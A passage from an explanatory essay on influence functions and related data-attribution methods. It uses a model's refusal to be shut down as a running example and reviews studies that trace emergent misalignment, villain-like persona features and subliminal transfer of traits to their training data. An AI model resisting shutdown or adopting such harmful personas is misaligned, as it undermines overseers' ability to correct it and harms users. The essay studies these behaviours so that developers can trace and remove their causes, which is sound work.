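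They then added examples in which an assistant refuses a harmful request. These resemble the unsafe examples in style but have the opposite content. EK-FAC's score fell to 0.33, while WildGuard's barely changed, at 0.82. Texts on the same subject that teach the opposite lesson seem to mislead attribution methods easily. In AI-risk writing, such a method may give similar scores to an essay on preventing deception and a story about a machine that gets away with it.

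EK-FAC did better at tracing facts. Jiao and colleagues planted false facts, for example by replacing Microsoft with Google, so that a method couldn't succeed just by matching words. EK-FAC's top 50 included 47 to 49 per cent of the supporting texts, compared with 24 to 31 per cent for a keyword search.

Sindlinger and colleagues trained one model on the full pretraining data and another on the same data without any sentence that had a certain property, such as a particular grammatical construction. They could then take queries that only the first model got right and check whether influence functions traced them to the removed sentences. They also subtracted the scores for an incorrect sentence ("The boy hurt herself") from those for the correct one, to separate the grammar from the topic. On average the top-ranked sentences were relevant, but they often lacked the property, and the results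 varied with the property, the method and the amount of training data.

These models were trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens, very little by current standards. The design also requires a property found in particular sentences, such as a grammatical form. A wish to avoid shutdown might instead come from a combination of texts about machines, people and death, none of which contains it alone. There would then be no clear set of sentences to remove.

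### Retraining tests of broader behaviour

Two studies from 2026 used EK-FAC to trace habits in models' free-form answers back to fine-tuning data, not pretraining data, and then retrained the models. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied whether a model admits that it can't answer a question. One of its queries asks how long it will be before artificial intelligence takes over the world, and the desired reply is that there isn't enough information.

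One study ranked the fine-tuning examples for four open models, with between 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, by influence score. It then retrained the models with the top 2.5 per cent either doubled in weight or deleted, and did the same with the bottom 2.5 per cent. The examples stayed in the same order each time to reduce noise. If the scores were right, doubling the weight of the top examples would strengthen the habit being traced and deleting them would weaken it. The effects were weak and inconsistent, and were sometimes the opposite of what the scores predicted.

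The same thing happened in a test of how safely a 7-billion-parameter model handled harmful requests. The model scored 0.841 on the HarmBench benchmark before any change. Doubling the examples that were supposed to make it safer lowered the score to 0.816, and deleting the same examples lowered it to 0.825.

Rewriting the examples worked much better. Luo and colleagues kept the instructions but replaced the replies with ones that taught the opposite habit, and the HarmBench score fell to 0.416. Rewriting random examples the same way lowered it only to 0.631. On another benchmark, the gap was tiny (0.334 against 0.346). As they point out, an influence score doesn't predict the effect of rewriting, since the new reply has a different gradient. The scores seem more useful for finding where in the data a change would matter than for measuring what the original text did there. If so, the high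 rank of the HAL scene might mainly mean that it matters how machines in stories respond when people leave them behind. Rewriting the scene so that HAL cheerfully agrees could then have a larger effect than deleting it.

In July 2026, Rosser and Lee also reported disappointing results from deletion, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. They fine-tuned OLMo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model, on 25,000 examples and studied seven habits, such as presenting both sides of an issue or telling users that their feelings are valid. For each habit, they removed the 10 per cent or 25 per cent of examples that a method ranked highest, then retrained. Only about 0.2 per cent of the examples contained anything like "your feelings are valid", yet removing the top 10 per cent didn't reduce that habit. Neither EK-FAC nor any of the methods that need less compute reliably beat random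 deletion, except for the habit of refusing harmful requests.

Rosser and Lee also ran a test in which they knew the cause. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations, and the resulting model gave broadly misaligned answers 18.7 per cent of the time. Removing the 6,000 examples that EK-FAC ranked highest lowered this to 12.2 per cent, only slightly better than the 13.9 per cent from removing 6,000 at random. Removing examples that a language model had picked out by reading and judging each one lowered the rate to zero.

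Their best guess is that the model learned the persistent habits in earlier training rather than in fine-tuning, as parts of an assistant persona that almost any fine-tuning data could bring out. Most of the habits appeared even when they fine-tuned the model only on coding problems. They haven't confirmed this explanation, and they used a shortened version of the normal fine-tuning.

The shutdown refusal may be a behaviour of this kind. Thousands of stories, scripts and conversations could each contribute a little to the character of a machine that likes its work and doesn't want to stop. If so, a developer could delete the HAL scene, the desert joke and everything else near the top of the list, then retrain, and the remaining texts would still teach the model that character. The refusal would hardly change, even if every score were accurate.

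## What is lost when the search covers a whole training corpus

If thousands of texts each made the refusal slightly more likely, the results of a search depend on how many of those texts it covers. Grosse and colleagues searched at least 10 million pieces of text, about 5 billion tokens, but developers now train models on trillions of tokens.

Computing gradients is the bottleneck. To score a text, a program runs it through the model and then works backward to get its gradient. Pretraining does the same work on every text, so scoring the whole corpus costs about as much as pretraining did. In 2023, Grosse and colleagues put that cost in the millions of dollars, and a researcher would pay it again for each answer traced separately.

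Saving the gradients doesn't help, because each one has a number for every parameter. At two bytes per number, one text's gradient for the 52-billion-parameter model takes up about 100 gigabytes, and 10 million gradients would take up a billion gigabytes. Grosse and colleagues note that reading a gradient from disk takes longer than calculating it again. Even for much smaller models, Sindlinger and colleagues found that a full search would take too much computation, so they scored a sample of 5 million sentences.

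### Searching fewer texts for many answers at once

One way to save money is to discard most of the corpus before calculating any gradients. Grosse and colleagues did this in the search that found the illness text, using a word-matching filter called TF-IDF. Their formula gives a word that appears in one text in a thousand ten times as much weight as a word that appears in half of the texts.

In his talk, *Studying LLM Generalization through Influence Functions*, Grosse called this approach unworkable because it added too much bias. The desert passage shares few unusual words with the refusal, so it would probably never have reached the calculation. The filter also makes queries hard to compare, because two answers may lead to different lists either because the influences differ or just because different words matched.

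The filter did help Grosse and colleagues decide how much of the unfiltered corpus to search. They estimated how many random texts they would need to find ten that were at least as influential as the filter's top ten. For most queries the estimate was about 5 million, so they searched at least 10 million to be safe. Meeting this modest standard should produce a list about as strong as the filtered one, but not necessarily the most influential texts in the corpus.

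Grosse and his colleagues also shared computation between queries, the answers being traced. A training text's gradient doesn't depend on the query, so one pass through the texts is enough to trace many queries, provided that all their gradients fit in memory. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, a query's gradient is a table of 4 million numbers. A rank-32 approximation replaces the table with 32 columns of 4,000 numbers and 32 rows of 1,000, a total of 160,000 numbers, or 25 times fewer. Grosse said this allowed batches of about 50 queries.

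On the shutdown query and the largest model, the compressed and full versions gave nearly the same scores, so compression seems to lose almost no accuracy. But it only cuts the compute per query by a factor of 50. Searching the whole corpus for 50 queries would still take as much compute as pretraining, and adding another query afterwards would mean repeating the search.

Grosse and colleagues scored only the MLP layers for simplicity, and the effect of this choice is harder to assess. If a story mainly taught the model to connect a threat with a character's reply several lines later, much of that learning might happen in the attention layers, and the story would score too low.

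### Compressing the training gradients

Researchers can save every gradient if they make each one much smaller. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) does this with a method called TrackStar. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on C4, a public collection of web text, and searched all 365 million passages in C4. TrackStar reduces each gradient to 65,536 numbers, each a random mixture of the original entries. The whole index takes up 87 terabytes, and later queries can use it without recalculating any training gradients.

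Compressing the gradients loses information. TrackStar's results improved as Chang and colleagues kept more numbers per gradient. The improvement had begun to level off at 65,536 numbers for their two smaller models but not for the 8-billion-parameter model, and they lacked the memory to go further. A model several times larger would presumably lose more.

Researchers usually justify random mixtures with the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which shows that they roughly preserve the distances between points. *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* (Hu, Hu et al., 2026) explains that this isn't enough, because an influence score depends on the inverse of the curvature matrix, and compression changes the matrix before it is inverted.

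The earlier two-parameter example shows the problem. The curvatures were 4 and 1, the answer's gradient was (2, 1), and the two texts had gradients (2, 0) and (0, 3). A program could compress every gradient to a single number, either by adding its two entries or by subtracting the second from the first. The compressed curvature is 5 with either method.

| Calculation without damping | Score of text A | Score of text B |
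|---|---|---|
| Full gradients | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Compressed by adding | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Compressed by subtracting | 0.4 | −0.6 |

In the last row, the more influential text appears to make the answer less likely. Real methods keep thousands of mixtures, so such errors partly cancel out. But Hu and colleagues prove that without damping, no general guarantee is possible unless the compressed gradient has at least as many numbers as there are directions with any curvature on the training data. In a very large network, that minimum is roughly the number of training texts, so 65,536 numbers are far too few for 365 million passages.

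Damping reduces the requirement, because directions with little curvature compared with λ then contribute very little. But damping can also reorder the texts, as it did with A and B.

In *Bergson*, a paper on data attribution software, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) ran a test that gives some idea of the practical loss. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, retrained it 400 times, and compared the results with summed influence scores. The rank correlation was 0.257 for EK-FAC with full gradients and 0.184 for TrackStar with compressed ones. The two methods differ in other ways too, so compression may not explain the whole gap. The gap is also small compared with the distance to MAGIC, which follows each text's effect through every step of training and reached 0.983.

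### How rare the highest scores are

How much a partial search of the corpus misses depends on how unequal the influence scores are. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1 per cent of texts accounted for 12 to 52 per cent of the positive influence, so an average text in that group had 14 to 107 times as much positive influence as an average text outside it. Scores above 0.1 were still rare.

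For the largest model, Grosse and colleagues fitted a curve to the top 500 scores from a scan of 5 million texts. For most queries, a power law fitted best, which means that scores ten times as high are rarer by a fixed factor, whatever the starting score. The exponent that sets this factor was 2.28 for the shutdown query.

The paper uses the exponent in two incompatible ways. In its formula, the share of texts scoring above a given level is proportional to that level raised to the power −2.28, so a tenfold higher score is 10^2.28, or about 190, times rarer. But Grosse and colleagues also remark that the fitted distribution for this query has an infinite standard deviation, which under the formula would require an exponent of 2 or less. The remark fits another common convention, in which the exponent describes how quickly the number of texts *near* a given score falls as the score rises.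 The share of texts *above* the score then falls with an exponent of 1.28, and a tenfold higher score is only about 19 times rarer.

The remark is probably what they intended. They state their formula with the condition that the exponent is greater than 1, which only the second convention needs.

The expected top score in a larger search depends heavily on which reading is correct. The highest of N scores is about the score that one text in N exceeds. If the corpus is 1,000 times larger than the sample, the expected top score is higher by a factor of 1,000^(1/2.28), or about 20, on the first reading, and by 1,000^(1/1.28), or about 220, on the second. That ratio is realistic because the open training data that OLMoTrace searches is about 900 times larger than the 5 billion tokens in the 2023 search.

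A power law can't hold indefinitely, though. Suppose the top score in the sample was 0.1. On the second reading, the corpus should contain a text with a score of about 22, and one more copy of that text would make the refusal more than 3 billion times as likely. That seems implausible unless the text contained the refusal itself. The fit is based on 500 texts, so it can't show where the power law stops holding. It does suggest that the unsearched part of the corpus could contain texts much more influential than the HAL scene.

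### The top ten as a sample

If the search covered a random thousandth of the corpus, each of the corpus's ten most influential texts had a one in a thousand chance of being included, so there is a 99 per cent chance that the published list for the refusal contains none of them. The HAL scene, first on the list, would rank around 1,000th in the whole corpus, and the tenth text around 10,000th. Another random sample of 10 million texts would have produced a different list.

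It therefore makes more sense to treat the ten texts as a small sample of the 10,000 or so most influential ones. None of the ten was AI-risk writing. If such writing made up a quarter of the 10,000, a random ten would include none of it about 6 per cent of the time, and if it made up a tenth, about 35 per cent of the time. The list is decent evidence that AI-risk writing doesn't dominate the texts behind the refusal, but it could easily be a sizeable minority of them. Four of the ten have machine characters, which suggests that such texts are common among the most influential, even though they must be much rarer in the corpus as a whole.

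### Influential texts that don't state the fact

Chang and colleagues avoided the sampling problem by searching the whole corpus, so they could check whether the top texts were the ones people would expect. For each of 5,415 facts, such as the country where Carleton College is located, they compared TrackStar's top ten passages with those from BM25, a word-matching search similar to TF-IDF.

The researchers checked whether any of the ten passages stated the fact. They also trained the finished model for one step on a single passage and measured how much the probability of the right answer changed.

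| Method | Facts with a passage in the top ten that states them | Average change in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | +0.83% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | +2.11% |

Word matching was better at finding passages that state the fact, but the passages TrackStar found had more than twice the effect on the model. In a smaller test with Wikipedia sentences, even the sentences labelled as stating the fact had less effect than those TrackStar found.

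Some of the influential passages make sense as clues. For the prompt that a man named Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top passage is a biography of a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. The model may have learned to guess the city from the name. For a prompt about a Dutch writer's native language, the top passage states that he was born in Amsterdam. Other passages look like noise. For the fact that Cadillac began in Detroit, the top passage is an advertisement for a podcast about comics.

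The second measure somewhat favours TrackStar, because one extra training step at the end is close to the change that an influence score estimates. Other comparisons are no clearer. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that BM25 beats gradient-based methods on some benchmarks and loses to them on others, but the cause is unclear because the benchmarks differ in their corpora, queries and tasks.

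So the desert passage shouldn't be dismissed as an influence on the refusal just because it doesn't mention machines. But the story of the truck dealer could be a real influence that people fail to recognise, or it could be noise, like the comics podcast. Searching more texts makes it harder to tell which, because each additional text could reach the top of the ranking by chance.

Chang and colleagues found that TRAK, an older method, got much worse as the search grew. They scored methods by how high the first passage stating the fact appeared, with 1 for a method that always put it first. TRAK scored 0.401 with 300 candidates per fact and 0.001 with 19.6 million. They attribute the drop largely to TRAK's gradients, which come from a different measure than the training loss and are corrected once per text instead of once per token. TRAK also doesn't scale the gradients to the same length,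 so long, irrelevant texts with large gradients can rank near the top. TrackStar does scale them, but its score is then a similarity between −1 and 1, which no longer estimates how much one more copy of a text would change the answer's probability.

### Pooling the scores

In *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) used TrackStar to study social reasoning in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, whose training data is public. They judged the scores of single documents too noisy to show which parts of the corpus supported which abilities. So they sorted the documents into 576 combinations of 24 topics and 24 formats, took up to 10,000 documents from each, and averaged the scores within each combination. The sample had 5.68 million documents out of about 1.26 billion, and the whole project took about 37,000 hours on high-end GPUs.

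The four benchmarks traced were SocialIQA, which asks about everyday social situations, and three that test school science, social sciences, and technical subjects. The average influence across the 576 groups followed a similar pattern for the last three, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.86, but SocialIQA's pattern correlated with theirs at 0.22 or less. The most helpful group for SocialIQA was the combination of literature and customer support, which was unhelpful for the other three. This would be hard to guess from the labels, but the documents in the group are short and full of dialogue.

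Matlin and colleagues then checked the scores with unlearning, which means training a finished model to become worse at chosen texts. For each topic, they had the model unlearn either the highest-scoring documents or random documents from the same topic, and compared how much accuracy it lost. Matlin and colleagues report these median differences:

| Benchmark | Extra accuracy lost by unlearning high-scoring documents (percentage points) |
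|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 1.60 |
| Technical subjects | 0.20 |
| Social sciences | 0.17 |
| School science | −0.26 |

The scores clearly passed the test only for SocialIQA. For school science, unlearning random documents did slightly more damage than unlearning the ones the scores picked out. Unlearning also changes a finished model, so it doesn't show what the model would have been like if it had never trained on those documents. Still, the test had a fair chance of showing that the scores were useless, and it didn't show that for the benchmark with the most distinctive pattern.

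### Comparing stories, essays and survival tales

The same approach could address the question about AI-risk writing much better than a list of the ten most influential texts can. Researchers would sort a corpus into fiction about AI, AI-risk writing and stories of human survival, with ordinary fiction and non-fiction about AI that doesn't discuss risk as controls. They would draw 10,000 texts from each group and score them against many differently worded refusals and against answers that consent to the shutdown. This would take 50,000 gradients, while the 2023 search needed 200 times as many. The comparison with controls would show whether risk essays matter more than other essays about AI, or whether the model just picks up the style of essays.

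Drawing equal numbers from each group prevents rare kinds of text from disappearing. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) does something similar when it samples a million web documents equally across 24 topics. But the averages then have to be multiplied by the size of each group. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Kind of text | Texts in the corpus | Average score (millionths) | Sum of scores |
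|---|---|---|---|
| AI-risk writing | 1 million | 3 | 3 |
| Fiction about AI | 2 million | 2 | 4 |
| Human survival stories | 50 million | 0.2 | 10 |

AI-risk writing has the most influence per text, but survival stories have the most in total. The average is what matters when deciding whether to publish one more essay, but a developer deciding what to filter out needs the total. That total is accurate only if the effects of single texts add up, which is doubtful for large groups of similar texts.

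Sorting the texts is difficult in practice. *Alignment Pretraining* describes a blocklist that flagged 9.3 per cent of a pretraining corpus for discussing AI or portraying artificial minds negatively. This shows that automatic sorting is feasible, but the blocklist removes both stories about HAL and essays on AI risk, so it doesn't separate the two. A language model could probably separate them by reading each flagged text, although a newspaper article about AI risk that retells a film would still be hard to classify.

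The heavy tail also makes group averages less reliable. With a finite standard deviation, scoring 100 times as many texts makes an average 10 times more precise. One reading of the shutdown exponent implies an infinite standard deviation, in which case the average becomes only about 2.7 times more precise, because a few extreme scores keep moving it. Researchers would have to check whether their group averages hold when they remove the top few texts.

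### Why outsiders can't do this for leading models

To trace Claude's or GPT's statements in this way, outsiders would need the model's parameters to compute gradients and the training corpus to count the texts of each kind. Companies share neither, and disclosure has declined. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores 13 developers on 100 indicators. The accompanying paper, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and that companies were most secretive about their training data and computing power.

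Some developers publish a model's parameters but not its training data. Outsiders can still do part of the analysis, because a text can be scored without being in the corpus, as the invented sentences about Zorald Pfaff were. They could collect their own stories and essays and estimate how much one more text of each kind would change the model's answer. But they would have to estimate the curvature from other data, and they couldn't calculate the total influence of each kind without knowing how many such texts the corpus contains.

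Models like OLMo 3 allow the full comparison, but the results may not carry over to other models. When Matlin and colleagues repeated their study on two other open models, the unlearning test held up, but the topics and formats that were helpful changed with the corpus. A 7-billion-parameter model may also have learned less about machines that want to survive than a leading model has. Anthropic has the parameters and the corpus for its own models, and scoring 50,000 texts would take little work compared with the search it ran in 2023.

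## Tracing misaligned behaviour learned after pretraining

Even a search of the whole pretraining corpus would miss anything a model learned later, and Grosse suspected that if models ever schemed, the cause would lie in fine-tuning. Researchers now have a convenient behaviour for testing whether they can trace what a model learns at that later stage.

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on code with security holes. The model then advocated enslaving humans and gave malicious advice on subjects unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment, meaning broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow harmful examples. Others have since produced it with bad medical, legal and financial advice. The researchers choose the harmful examples, so they know which dataset caused the change, but they don't know which examples contributed most to it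 or why bad advice on one subject affects answers about others.

### Why fine-tuning is harder to trace

Fine-tuning may use only a few thousand examples to adjust billions of parameters, so many parameter settings fit the examples equally well. Which of these settings fine-tuning reaches depends partly on the pretrained parameters it starts from.

An example with invented numbers shows how fine-tuning on harmful medical advice can make a model harmful on other topics. Suppose a model's tendency to give harmful medical advice is a + 3b, where a affects only medical answers and b controls a villainous persona that adds 3b to the harmfulness of every answer. Both parameters start at zero, and the fine-tuning examples require a total of 2. Setting a = 2 and b = 0 would fit the examples perfectly and make the model harmful only on medical questions. But gradient descent, the usual training procedure,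 moves each parameter in proportion to its effect on the output, so b moves three times as far as a. Training ends with a = 0.2 and b = 0.6. The persona supplies 1.8 of the required 2 and also adds 1.8 to the harmfulness of every non-medical answer.

If pretraining had given the persona a weight of one third instead of 3, the same examples would have taught a mostly narrow habit, and the persona would have added only 0.2. An influence function applied to the fine-tuning data would correctly give the medical examples high scores for the villainous answers, but it would miss the pretraining texts that gave the persona its weight, which matter just as much to the result.

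Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, a research update from June 2026, gives related reasons why deleting suspicious examples often fails to remove a trait. SFT, or supervised fine-tuning, trains a model on example replies. These examples may not determine how the model should behave in the situations researchers later test, so it relies on what it learned in pretraining, which deleting examples doesn't change. Or the model may have adopted the assistant persona that best fits all the examples, and those left after filtering still fit it. The update adds that attribution has trouble with such traits too, because it usually estimates the effect of removing only a little data.

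### Persona features in four open models

If fine-tuning brings out a persona the model already has, researchers can look for that persona inside the model. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues did this for four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (August 2026). They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's internal activations as a combination of a few features from a list of 131,000 or more. Each feature tends to respond to one recognisable kind of text, such as sarcasm or requests to break rules.

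Researchers fine-tuned each model they studied on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful advice about medicine, law or security, and separately on sound advice about the same subject. After training on harmful advice, between 17 and 35 per cent of the answers to open-ended questions were misaligned, as judged by another language model, compared with at most 0.4 per cent after training on sound advice. The researchers then compared the average activation of each feature in the two versions, so that changes due to the subject alone would cancel out. Harmful advice strengthened features for jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its rules), sarcasm, manipulation and role-play. It weakened features for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity.

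Most of the 200 features that increased most had no obvious connection to misalignment, so Vetter and colleagues read their descriptions and chose about 30 candidates per model. They tested these by steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the model's activations as it writes. They steered the models fine-tuned only on sound advice, and counted a result only if at most 10 per cent of the answers were incoherent.

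| Model | Strongest feature | Misaligned answers with steering | Highest rate after harmful fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Harmful jailbreak persona | 62.1% | 35.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Prescriptive gender morality | 35.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Propagandistic praise | 24.6% | 27.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Machiavellian strategist | 16.3% | 26.7% |

Steering with about a fifth of the candidate features produced misaligned answers. In the three models where random features from the same top 200 were also tested, those features almost never did. Turning down a feature for megalomaniac declarations in the misaligned versions of Gemma 2 cut the rate of misaligned answers to about 1 per cent. So these features do affect the behaviour. However, how much fine-tuning had raised a feature didn't predict how strongly steering with it would misalign the model, so ranking features by that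 change would have been a poor guide to causes even at this first step.

### From persona features to web documents

Vetter and colleagues next asked what kind of pretraining text the features correspond to. They used a sample of a million web documents from an open corpus because the models' developers don't publish their own. For each of 23 of the features that had caused misalignment, they ranked the documents by the feature's average activation over their tokens.

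Some of the top documents were about villains, often on fan pages for fictional characters. Others were about domination and coercive control, including first-person accounts of abuse and reports by vigilantes who described harm as self-defence. The sarcasm features responded to documents that shared a mocking tone but covered very different subjects. Non-fiction about AI risk is not among the recurring themes reported. One of the Gemma 3 features is labelled "AI Colonization Briefing", and turning it down strongly reduced misalignment for all three kinds of advice, but the label alone is weak evidence of what the feature represents.

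The researchers then fine-tuned a model on the 1,000 documents that most activated each feature. The feature became stronger in 21 of 23 cases, so the documents pushed the model in the expected direction. To test whether such documents would also cause misalignment, they took three features, filtered the top 50,000 documents for each, and had a language model write a matching user prompt for each document. They kept the best 1,000 pairs. In one version, the reply was the document's human-written text with web clutter removed. In another, a language model used the document only as inspiration for a new question and answer.

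The human texts didn't reliably cause misalignment. The highest rate of misaligned answers was 4.6 per cent, in a run where 32 per cent of the answers were incoherent. With the synthetic pairs, 10.4 per cent of Gemma 3's answers were misaligned and under 10 per cent were incoherent. Pairs made for one model's feature also caused misalignment in another model. Part of the effect came from the synthetic format alone, since 4.0 per cent of Gemma 3's answers were misaligned in the comparable run with pairs inspired by random documents. Across models and settings, the odds of a misaligned answer were about 2.3 times as high with the top-ranked documents as with random ones.

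Vetter and colleagues can't tell whether the synthetic pairs worked because of their question-and-answer format or because a language model had phrased them. They suggest that fine-tuning may attach a persona from pretraining to the assistant role, so the synthetic pairs point to the persona without having to teach it.

### Why a high rank is weak evidence of a cause

A document can strongly activate a villain feature because the finished model recognises a villain in it. Someone who learned about villains from fairy tales will likewise recognise one in a crime novel they are reading for the first time. The model may have learned the concept from quite different documents, which may rank lower by activation.

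The fine-tuning test could have closed this gap, but it failed with human-written text. That failure doesn't rule out the documents as a cause, because training on a thousand pages at the end, written as replies to a user, is very different from pretraining on millions of pages. Vetter and colleagues say that the direct test, adding or removing such documents before or during pretraining, was beyond their budget. Their ranking therefore leaves open whether the villain stories created the features.

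*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) replaces the usual influence-function query, a particular answer, with a direction in the model's activations that represents a concept such as "evil". In the formula q · (G + λI)⁻¹ · r, the vector q then gives the parameter changes that would strengthen the concept as the model processes a prompt. The method still uses EK-FAC for the curvature, so it is an influence function, unlike a ranking by activation.

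They then simplified the calculation in steps. Leaving out the curvature matrix and the way activations depend on parameters gives a simple product of the concept's direction and the training text's gradient. They call it projection difference when that gradient is approximated by the difference between the activations for the training reply and for the model's own reply to the same prompt. Leaving out the model's own reply as well gives what Kowal and colleagues call a vector filter, which measures only how strongly the text activates the concept. Vetter and colleagues ranked their web documents in nearly this way. On 1,000 examples, the vector filter took 57 seconds and the full calculation took 1,170.

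Kowal and colleagues tested all of these methods on two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, with fine-tuning data that was half harmless and half harmful. The harmful halves were abnormal opinions, insecure code, bad medical advice or mistakes in school mathematics. For each method, they removed the examples with the highest or lowest scores, trained again and had a judge rate how evil or sycophantic the answers were. Influence functions aimed at a concept worked best throughout. The vector filter did well when the harmful examples resembled the test questions, but it sometimes failed completely to find the mathematical mistakes. Vetter and colleagues used the vector filter to rank web pages, which differ from a chatbot's answers at least as much as school mathematics does, so they used it under the conditions where it is weakest.

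The same study shows how a single answer can mislead. A fine-tuned model advised a user on taking revenge with a black-market weapon, and also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free speech. When Kowal and colleagues grouped the influential training examples by feature, ordinary influence functions picked out legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences, while influence on the "evil" direction picked out conspiracy theories, criminality and historical oppression. A similar direction for "wants to keep running" might separate the prototype's wish to continue from its chatty style, but somebody would first have to find that direction and show that its label is accurate.

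The simplest method, the vector filter, did best on real conversations. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on the OpenAssistant dataset, which was written by volunteers and is 2 to 3 per cent toxic, raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Fine-tuning on only the 5 per cent of examples that the filter rated safest gave the same instruction-following score, with an evil score of 0.8. This helps developers, but selecting safe data is a different task from finding out where a behaviour came from.

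### Some bad advice matters more

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, give the clearest evidence that influence functions can find the examples behind emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned the open 7-billion-parameter model OLMo 3 on 5,900 pieces of wrong or unsafe career advice, and repeated the study with advice about cars and education. Every example was bad, so a method couldn't succeed just by separating bad advice from good.

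They built their query from ten answers to each of 44 questions. A judge scored how misaligned each answer was, and they subtracted the average score for that question. They then weighted each answer's gradient by this adjusted score, which could be positive or negative. Whatever the ten answers had in common, such as being in English or giving advice, largely cancelled out, which would not happen when tracing a single answer. They ranked the training examples with EK-FAC and with gradient similarity, which measures the angle between two gradients and ignores the curvature. For every filtering test, they trained 12 models with different random seeds.

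| Training data (career advice) | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| All examples | about 45% |
| Without a random 20% | about 45% |
| Without the most influential 20% | about 40% |
| Without the least influential 20% | almost 55% |

Removing the examples that WildGuard, the classifier for unsafe text, rated most harmful barely changed the rate. The influence scores also predicted the rate across their whole range. When Paulo and colleagues sorted the data by influence into ten equal groups and trained on one group at a time, the most influential tenth gave a rate about 20 percentage points above a random tenth, and the least influential about 20 points below. Gradient similarity did nearly as well as EK-FAC, so accounting for curvature helped only a little.

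This is more encouraging than what Rosser and Lee found. In their study, deleting the examples EK-FAC ranked highest worked barely better than deleting examples at random. It isn't clear why the two studies differ. Even here, the model gave misaligned answers 40 per cent of the time without the highest-scoring fifth of its data, so the remaining examples were enough to cause misalignment.

The ranking depended on the model as well as the data. Paulo and colleagues tested ten other models and found that scores from one model were usually less effective for filtering another's data. For advice about cars, the rankings of most models correlated at 0.3 to 0.6. For the other two subjects, some correlations were negative. Two runs of the same model with different seeds correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. This fits the calculation with a and b, in which the effect of an example depends on the model's state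 after pretraining. It is another reason to doubt that traces of open models carry over to Claude.

They couldn't explain why some advice had a much stronger effect. Influential examples were somewhat more overconfident and more obviously wrong, but selecting examples by those qualities worked less well than selecting them by influence.

### Reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning uses a fixed set of examples, but in reinforcement learning the model writes its own. It answers a prompt several times, a program or another model scores the answers, and training makes the better ones more likely. Removing one answer would change the model slightly, which would change everything it wrote afterwards, so there is no fixed corpus for estimating what would have happened without that answer. An answer's effect also depends on how it scored against the others.

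*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) introduced BehaviorTrace, a test in which the cause of the behaviour was known. (A rollout is one answer that the model generates in training.) The test taught a model with 1.5 billion parameters to reply to the nonsense word "frobnitz" with the nonsense word "QZXBT". Ten written examples first gave the model a slight tendency to do this. Then, over the first 200 of 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, a random half of the answers could earn a bonus for containing "QZXBT". In an earlier, closely matched set-up, retraining without the boosted answers lowered the behaviour by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs, while removing as many random answers changed nothing, so the boosted answers had an effect that a tracing method could detect.

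Nautiyal tested several methods related to influence functions that compare gradients, but not EK-FAC. They did about as well as ranking answers by gradient size alone, which ignores the behaviour. About 40 per cent of the answers they ranked highest were boosted ones, compared with the 9 per cent expected by chance.

The reason is how this kind of training weights answers. The model writes four answers to a prompt, and each answer's weight is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one answer earns 8 and the others earn 0, the weights are about 1.7 and −0.6. If all four earn the same score, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing. The bonus created differences between answers, so steps with a bonus had large gradients. The methods had found the steps in which the model was learning something, but within those steps they did no better than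 chance.

Nautiyal also scored individual answers newly generated from a saved version of the model. The measure is how often a method ranks an answer with the planted word above one without it from the same group, after adjusting for each answer's fluency, as measured by the model. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Run | Direction of the gradient | Size of the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.49 | 0.73 |
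| Second | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Third | 0.63 | 0.74 |

The first run alone suggests that size matters and direction doesn't. The second supports the opposite conclusion, although the runs differed only in their random seeds. The second model's 0.62 fell to 0.53 with a fresh set of answers.

One result held in all three runs. The gradient of the planted word, separated from the rest of the answer, pointed in a similar direction to a query built from places where the model had used the word itself. It didn't match a query in which Nautiyal had put the word at the start of a reply. This is a reason to trace shutdown refusals that a model produced itself, since an invented refusal might lead to other texts. The study is small, and a nonsense word is much easier to locate than an attitude to shutdown, which has no particular wording. If tracing is this unstable in the easy case, there is little reason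 to trust a single trace in a harder one.

### Traits that the data does not show

The 2023 traces relied on people reading the top-ranked texts and recognising what they were about, but some training data contains nothing a reader could recognise. Anthropic's researchers describe an example they call subliminal learning. A "teacher" model that likes owls writes sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on the numbers comes to prefer owls too. The student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 per cent of the time, against 12 per cent for students of a neutral teacher, according to Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* (2026). Misalignment can pass from teacher to student in the same way. The effect occurs only when teacher and student share the same base model, so it can't explain what a model picks up from human essays. It matters for fine-tuning,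 where developers often train one model on another's replies.

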